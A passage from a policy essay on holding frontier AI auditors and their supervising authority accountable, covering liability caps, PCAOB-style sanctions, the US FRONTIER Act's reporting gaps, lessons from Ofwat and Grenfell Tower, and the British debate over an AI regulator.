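which is the auditor's whole profit, and an insurer would charge more than that. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and has far more money.

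However, a small firm can lose no more than it owns. If this auditor had $10 million in assets, its expected loss from lawsuits would be only about $30,000 a year, far too little to deter it from saving $1 million on a careless audit. Liability would mostly drive away the large accounting firms, which have a lot to lose, and leave the work to small firms that could close after a disaster. Immunity may therefore weaken deterrence less than its critics expect.

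It has other drawbacks, though. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, victims would have nobody to sue, whereas the women with PIP breast implants could sue the certifier. Lawsuits also uncover documents that show how an auditor worked. Without lawsuits, discipline depends almost entirely on what King calls the "stark binary incentive" of keeping or losing the licence.

Financial auditors in the United States have no comparable immunity. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue an auditor that certified false accounts, and the auditor must show that it investigated reasonably. Other investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness, but clients can sue for negligence. In 2018 a judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank, which had collapsed in 2009. PwC settled for $335 million the next year and stayed in business. Germany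 caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence or intent.

A cap like Germany's would probably suit IVOs better than near-total immunity. If the law required each IVO to carry, say, $50 million of insurance and made it liable for negligence up to that amount, an insurer would know its maximum loss and have a reason to check the IVO's methods. The insurance would cover only a fraction of the damage from a catastrophe, so victims would still depend mainly on the developer for compensation.

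California's SB 813 gives IVOs no immunity, so ordinary state law decides whether a victim can sue them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. A developer can offer its audit as evidence that it was careful, and the victim can reply that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored it. This gives developers a reason to pay for a rigorous audit, because a jury is more likely to believe it.

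### Sanctions short of losing the licence

The FRONTIER Act has few punishments short of revocation for a poor auditor. Section 5(o) forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in section 5(p) apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would face revocation and perhaps prosecution under the general law on false statements to the federal government. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring a careless IVO to take corrective action, but those rules could not add fines, because an agency cannot impose fines without permission from Congress.

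The PCAOB has many more options for disciplining the auditors of listed companies. When its inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the board keeps that part of the report private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. The board can censure a firm for breaking the rules, order training, impose a fine or restrict the firm's work. It can also suspend or bar individuals and cancel the firm's registration. It can use suspensions, restrictions and the largest fines only for deliberate or reckless conduct or repeated negligence. Congress originally set the maximum fine for a firm at $2 million for each ordinary violation and $15 million for each serious one, and both limits have since risen with inflation.

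| Sanction | PCAOB | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs |
|---|---|---|
| Private criticism, published if the firm does not improve | Yes | No provision |
| Compulsory training or an outside monitor | Yes | Only if regulations add it |
| Fine | Yes | None |
| Limits on new work | Yes | Only if regulations add them |
| Ban on an individual | Yes | No provision |
| Loss of permission to audit | Yes | Compulsory on six findings |

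In 2016 the board used several of these sanctions against Deloitte's Brazilian firm, which had issued false audit reports and altered documents to mislead inspectors. The firm paid $8 million and accepted an outside monitor, extra training and a ban on some new audit work until the monitor confirmed that the firm had improved. The board also barred several former partners. The firm's existing clients kept their auditor, which would matter even more in a market with only three or four IVOs.

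The power to bar individuals would also be useful in AI. If an IVO lost its licence because its lead assessor had hidden a finding, the bill would not stop that person from joining another IVO. The PCAOB's 12-month privacy period would be too long, since a developer may replace a model several times in a year, but 60 days might be enough for an IVO to correct its methods.

Fines alone would not deter carelessness. If the authority had a 20 per cent chance of discovering a careless audit that saved $1 million, the fine would have to exceed $5 million to make carelessness unprofitable. That is more than the auditor with three clients earns in a year. The authority would also need to use limits on new work and bans on individuals as deterrents.

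## Answering to parliament, courts and the public

Every sanction on a developer or an auditor depends on an official choosing to use it. If the supervising authority neglects its work, someone outside has to notice, ask why and act on the answer. In an influential 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship in which a person or body must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can ask questions and pass judgement, and may face consequences.

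An authority meets only part of this definition if it publishes a long annual report but never has to answer questions about it, or if its minister can dismiss its head but never finds out what the authority does.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give different people different parts of this power over its Under Secretary.

| Who can ask | What they would receive | What they could do about neglect |
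|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Whatever the Secretary demands | Dismiss the Under Secretary |
| Congress | A yearly summary of safety incidents | Hold hearings, or change the law or the budget |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports and IVO reports | Sue developers for breaches |
| Courts | Reasons for a decision under challenge | Overturn it, or order action that the law requires |
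| The public | A list of registered developers, and decisions on coverage thresholds | Vote and complain |

Only the Secretary could both demand a full explanation and dismiss the Under Secretary, who would take office without Senate confirmation.

Britain gives much of its regulation to arm's-length bodies. Parliament and public inquiries have examined these bodies repeatedly, so there is good evidence on how such arrangements fail.

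### Ofwat and the ministers behind it

Ofwat has regulated water companies' prices in England and Wales since privatisation in 1989. The Environment Agency polices pollution in England, an inspectorate checks drinking water, and ministers set the priorities. In April 2025 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, found that no regulator was responsible for proactively inspecting sewers and treatment works to prevent environmental harm.

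An independent commission led by Sir Jon Cunliffe recommended in July 2025 that the government abolish Ofwat and give its work to a single water regulator. The commission thought Ofwat had relied too much on comparing companies' data from a distance and had too little engineering knowledge of each company. It also criticised governments for not giving the regulators clear long-term priorities. Ministers agreed the same day to abolish Ofwat, and published their plans in a white paper in January 2026. Ofwat keeps its duties until legislation replaces it.

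Abolition is about the most severe consequence a regulator can face, but ministers had contributed to the failure too. Successive governments had wanted both low bills and heavy investment without deciding which mattered more. They had also cut the Environment Agency's grant for environmental protection from about £120 million a year to about £40 million over the decade to 2020. When sewage in rivers became a national scandal, voters could hardly tell how much to blame the regulators and how much to blame the ministers who had set their goals and budgets.

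This would probably happen again with AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary receives the IVOs' reports, but only the Secretary can restrict a model. After a disaster, the Secretary could claim that the Under Secretary never gave a warning, and the Under Secretary could reply that only the Secretary had the power to act. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order, but not before ignoring an IVO's warning, so there might be no record of what either of them thought. The Secretary could then dismiss the Under Secretary, even if the Under Secretary's office had never had enough money to do the job.

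Ministries are often poor at overseeing the bodies they sponsor. In 2016 the National Audit Office (NAO) compared several departments and found that they did not agree on how closely to watch different kinds of arm's-length body. In 2021 it found that departments did not consistently follow the government's own guidance when setting up new ones. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about the NAO's findings, has made similar criticisms.

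AI would make this problem worse, because the supervising authority might be the only office in government that understood frontier models. A sponsoring department could check whether the authority kept to its budget, but would struggle to judge whether it was right to accept an auditor's methods. The department needs at least a few technical people of its own, or outside advisers who do not work for the authority.

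### What legislators can see

A legislature could make up for a weak department by questioning the regulator itself. *Who watches the watchdogs?*, published by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in February 2024, examined how well the UK Parliament did this. The committee found that Parliament's scrutiny of the country's around 90 regulators was piecemeal and tended to come after something had gone wrong, according to Insurance Business' *UK regulatory system needs urgent reform says House of Lords*. The committee was also concerned about whether regulators could act independently of government.

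A House of Lords committee's main proposal was an Office for Regulatory Performance, which would investigate regulators and support select committees much as the National Audit Office (NAO) does. The office would answer to Parliament (Markson, 2024, *Government should create NAO-like watchdog to scrutinise regulators, peers say*). Maddy Bishop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, considered the committee's diagnosis accurate but thought some of its proposals needed more detail.

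The Conservative government published its reply on 16 May 2024, six days before it called a general election. A Labour minister responded for the new government in a Lords debate in September. Neither government set up the office. Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate* (2024) records one speaker in that debate saying that digital regulation suffered from conflicting objectives, inadequate expertise and "the habit of information overload instead of transparency".

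The FRONTIER Act would give Congress too little information. By 1 January 2028 and every year after, the Under Secretary would report on critical safety incidents to Congress and the president, but only in anonymous, combined form. If developer A had two of the 15 incidents in one year and eight of the 12 in the next, the annual report would show a fall of a fifth, even though A's incidents had quadrupled. The report would also omit any incident the Under Secretary had not reviewed. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could leave reports from the public unread.

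Developers may report more fully if they don't expect to be named at a congressional hearing. Congress could protect them by publishing the combined figures and sending a confidential breakdown by company to the responsible committees.

Congress would learn more about emergency orders. The Secretary must send four committees a copy of each order within three days, tell them within seven days of an order ending, and report on the use of the power every six months. But section 8(i) does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about warnings that did not lead to an order. If IVOs referred five dangerous models in a year and the Secretary acted on none of them, the six-monthly reports could accurately show no orders.

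The public would see even less. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a restriction could last 45 days without any official announcement. Journalists could not obtain the IVOs' findings through information requests, because section 5(r) exempts their reports from such requests.

The legislature also needs measures that show whether supervision works. An authority can easily count the licences it has issued and the reports it has read, but both numbers can rise while auditors get worse. The share of serious faults that auditors missed is much more informative, and US officials can calculate it for hospital accreditors. An AI authority will have this figure only if it regularly repeats some of the auditors' work.

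### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the walls with combustible insulation and, over it, aluminium panels filled with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In September 2024, the final report of a public inquiry led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, described how those materials got past certifiers, testers, inspectors and government officials.

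Arconic, which made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, had test results showing that they burned far worse when folded into box-shaped cassettes, as they were on the tower, than when riveted flat. It did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, which in 2008 issued a misleading certificate that did not warn of the difference. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, but that the BBA had made this easier by failing to apply its own checks properly. The BBA depended on fees from manufacturers and was too willing to accommodate them.

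Celotex, which made most of the insulation, arranged a fire test in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment, a government laboratory that ministers had privatised in 1997. The test wall contained extra fire-resistant boards in critical places, which the laboratory's report did not mention. Celotex then marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings. An organisation representing council building inspectors certified the insulation without properly checking Celotex's claims.

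The local council's building control inspectors had to check that the refurbishment met the building regulations. The officer in charge was overworked and inadequately trained, and the council signed off the work. Across the country, private inspectors competed with councils for inspection work, so both had a reason to keep builders happy.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the country's only national accreditation body, was responsible for checking whether organisations like the British Board of Agrément were competent. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

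The housing ministry wrote the fire safety guidance. In a test it commissioned in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but the ministry neither published the result nor tightened the rules. In 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. The coroner asked the ministry in 2013 to review its guidance, but officials showed no urgency. The Inquiry concluded that ministers' enthusiasm for cutting regulation had led the ministry to ignore or delay even matters of life and death. A relatively junior official was in charge of the guidance, with too little oversight from his superiors.

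Builders and inspectors could therefore point to the certificates, while the certifiers relied on the manufacturers and UKAS trusted the certifiers, so each could assume that another had checked. The ministry left all of them to apply guidance it had been slow to correct. By the end of 2025, more than eight years after the fire, prosecutors had not charged anyone over the deaths.

Some arithmetic shows what this kind of reliance costs. If three bodies each examine a product independently and each misses half of all dangerous faults, the chance that a fault gets past all three is

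0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

If the second and third bodies just accept the first one's certificate, the chance is 50 per cent, even though the product is recorded as having passed three checks.

AI oversight could easily develop the same weakness. California's agency might accept an auditor because an accreditation body had approved it under ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditation body might have looked mainly at the auditor's procedures, and the auditor might have relied on test logs the developer supplied. A federal official could then rely on California's approval. To prevent this, the law should require each body to state what it examined itself and what it accepted from others. It should also specify who must act when one of them finds a fault, because otherwise each may do nothing, assuming that another will act.

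The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator and a single secretary of state responsible for fire safety, which was then split among three departments. The government accepted most of this in 2025, but would not let the regulator test and certify products, because the regulator would then be supervising its own work. An AI authority that ran dangerous-capability tests would have the same conflict. Some other office, such as the national auditor, would have to arrange for outsiders to check those tests.

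### A stronger regulator without enough staff

Parliament's main response to the fire, the Building Safety Act 2022, created a Building Safety Regulator with much stronger powers. Since October 2023, nobody in England may start building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high without the regulator's approval. The regulator, not the developer, decides who inspects the project. It was supposed to decide on each application for a new building within 12 weeks.

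In 2025, building developers often waited nine months or more for the regulator to decide their applications. The regulator had too few specialists, so it had to assemble a team for each application from councils, fire services and private firms. It complained that many applications were poor, and developers replied that it had not explained what it wanted. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported in December 2025 that the delays had also held up the removal of dangerous cladding from existing buildings, so some of the residents the regulator was created to protect stayed in unsafe homes for longer.

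A small shortage of staff can cause a long queue. If an authority receives ten applications a month and can decide seven, 36 will be waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait more than five months before anyone looks at its file.

It was also hard to tell who was responsible for the delays. The regulator was part of the Health and Safety Executive, which the Department for Work and Pensions sponsored, while the housing ministry set building safety policy. In June 2025 the government announced new leaders for the regulator and more in-house specialists, and in January 2026 it made the regulator a separate body under the housing ministry.

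Whether an AI authority would have the same trouble depends on what AI developers can do while it decides. Construction could not start while the Building Safety Regulator was deciding, so property developers complained loudly and ministers intervened. Under the FRONTIER Act, an understaffed office that licensed no IVOs would leave very large developers unexamined, and they would have no reason to complain. If a law instead required an auditor's approval before every release, delay would hold up valuable products and put ministers under pressure to weaken the checks. A legislature could reduce both dangers by requiring the authority to publish its waiting times and to warn legislators formally when waits exceed a set limit.

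### The British debate over an AI regulator

Britain has no regulator for frontier developers or their auditors. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent, so Parliament can hardly blame it for missing a danger in a model it had no access to. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the others, leaving some victims without redress. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the new regulator would be an independent statutory body that receives concerns from the public, sets codes of practice and imposes sanctions.

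Critics doubt that a single regulator could know enough about all the fields that use AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, opposed a single regulator in a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wants existing regulators to apply shared principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services. At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and in February they asked for closer cooperation and more money.

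The critics have a good point about everyday uses of AI. A medical regulator will usually know more about a faulty diagnostic tool than a general AI office would. The objection is weaker for auditors of frontier developers, because the same few models are used in every sector and no existing regulator has the job of judging whether an auditor tested them properly. A single regulator with only that job would need far fewer kinds of expertise than the one the human rights committee proposed.

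The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came closer to this narrower idea in November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could require independent verification of safety claims and stop a model's release. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, while the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules.

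This gives MPs a clearer idea of whom to question than the FRONTIER Act gives Congress. But after Grenfell, a law with three responsible bodies should also cover how they deal with one another. The regulator should have to respond by a set date if the institute warns that a model is dangerous, and ministers should have to answer in public if the regulator thinks their limits are out of date.

The government has not accepted either committee's main proposal. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the business committee in September that he was still considering the full range of interventions. The reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government had missed the deadline. When the reply came later that month, it contained no commitment to an AI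 Bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government promised only to keep the existing framework under review. A select committee can ask a minister to explain, but it can't make the minister answer on time or change policy.

It is also unclear which minister Parliament should hold responsible. Narayan holds a post in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of Commons committees, that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. His involvement may speed up decisions,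 but if an important warning went unanswered, MPs would first have to find out who had received it.

### The danger of interference

A minister who is more clearly responsible for a regulator also has more reason to interfere with it. In January 2025 the British government pushed out the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because it wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's British business, and the authority had just gained new powers over the largest technology companies. Ministers may reasonably want a regulator to consider growth, but every other regulator could see that its own chairman might be removed for annoying large companies.

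An AI authority would be more exposed to pressure than most. It would deal with a few very rich companies, and its government might be a customer of the same companies or see them as national champions. A minister might press it to approve a lenient auditor, or to act against a developer that had fallen out with the government. The unexplained halt to CAISI's publications suggests how hard it is for outsiders to tell legitimate coordination from pressure.

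Ministers should set general policy for the authority rather than make it fully independent, because voters should be able to influence its choices about risk. But ministers should stay out of individual cases. A minister could decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, for instance, but could not tell the authority whether a particular auditor had done good work. If the law does allow ministers to intervene in a case, they should do it in writing and in public.

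In Britain, the senior official in a government department is personally responsible to Parliament for its spending. An official who thinks a minister's plan would waste money can ask for a written direction before carrying it out. The direction goes to the National Audit Office, which normally informs the Public Accounts Committee. The minister still decides but has to take responsibility for the decision, and the request alone sometimes makes a minister reconsider. An AI authority could use the same procedure if a minister wanted it to license an auditor it considered unfit, or to drop an investigation.

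Fixed terms also help. The head of the authority has less to fear from making an unwelcome decision if the term lasts, say, six years and a minister can dismiss the head only for misconduct or incapacity. A single term removes the temptation to please ministers in the hope of reappointment. Britain and most American states could write these protections into law, but the Supreme Court's recent rulings on dismissal largely prevent Congress from doing so. Congress could still require the president or the Secretary to explain a dismissal to it in writing within a few days, which would at least help senators decide what to ask about.

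### Reports, audits and complaints

Legislators can only question an authority effectively if they have figures that reveal poor work. An AI authority should publish at least these every year:

- how many audit files it inspected for each auditor, and in how many it found a serious fault
- how often a repeat test contradicted an auditor's result
- how many corrective actions auditors recommended, and how many developers refused
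- the typical and longest times it took to respond to a serious warning
- how many specialist posts were vacant
- which developers changed auditor, and why.

The longest response time is as important as the average. If an authority answers 11 warnings in five days each and a twelfth in 180 days, the average is about 20 days and the median is five. A committee that saw only those two figures would not know that one warning went unanswered for six months.

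The law should also name one minister who answers for the whole system, including its funding. Each year the authority could state how much it needed, and the minister could publish how much it got, with reasons for any difference. If supervision then failed for lack of staff, voters would know who had refused to pay for them. The Grenfell Inquiry similarly proposed that the government keep a public record of safety recommendations from select committees, coroners and public inquiries, with the action it had taken on each or its reasons for refusing. Such a record might have shown MPs how little the housing ministry had done after the Lakanal House fire.

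National auditors should have access to the files of the authority and of the private bodies it relies on. The GAO can already examine federal agencies, so it could inspect the Under Secretary's work without new powers. The FRONTIER Act also requires it to evaluate the independence of IVOs, but section 7 gives it no right to see their records, so an IVO with something to hide could refuse to share them. Britain's NAO likewise focuses on public bodies and would not normally examine a private audit firm. Legislators could require private auditors, as a condition of their licence, to give the national auditor access to their files.

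Courts are better at stopping an authority from exceeding its powers than at making it use them. If a developer challenged a final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the court would have to set a timetable within ten days. Someone who thought the Under Secretary had been too lenient would first have to show a concrete injury of their own, and could then ask a judge only to enforce a specific legal duty. For example, a court could order the Under Secretary to review incident reports from developers, which the office is required to do ("shall"), but probably not reports from the public, which it "may" review. British courts are more willing to hear campaign groups, but they also consider whether a regulator acted lawfully and rarely whether its technical judgement was right.

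People who would not go to court still need a way to complain. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it gives them no way to complain about an auditor's poor work or the Under Secretary's failure to act. A tester who knew that an IVO had invented results might not know where to send the evidence. The authority should accept such complaints, acknowledge them within a fixed time and publish how many it upholds.

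Complaints about the authority itself should go to someone independent of it. In Britain, people can ask an MP to refer a complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. After Equitable Life, a large insurer, nearly collapsed in 2000, the Ombudsman investigated the officials who had supervised it and in 2008 made ten findings of maladministration. The Ombudsman could not order compensation, but in 2010 the government set aside about £1.5 billion for policyholders, some of whom had died by then.

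Complaints also help only if the people who receive them take them seriously. Residents of Grenfell Tower had warned about fire safety for years. In November 2016, a residents' blog predicted that only a catastrophe would expose their landlord's failings. The Inquiry found that the organisation managing the tower had come to regard some of its critics as militant troublemakers.
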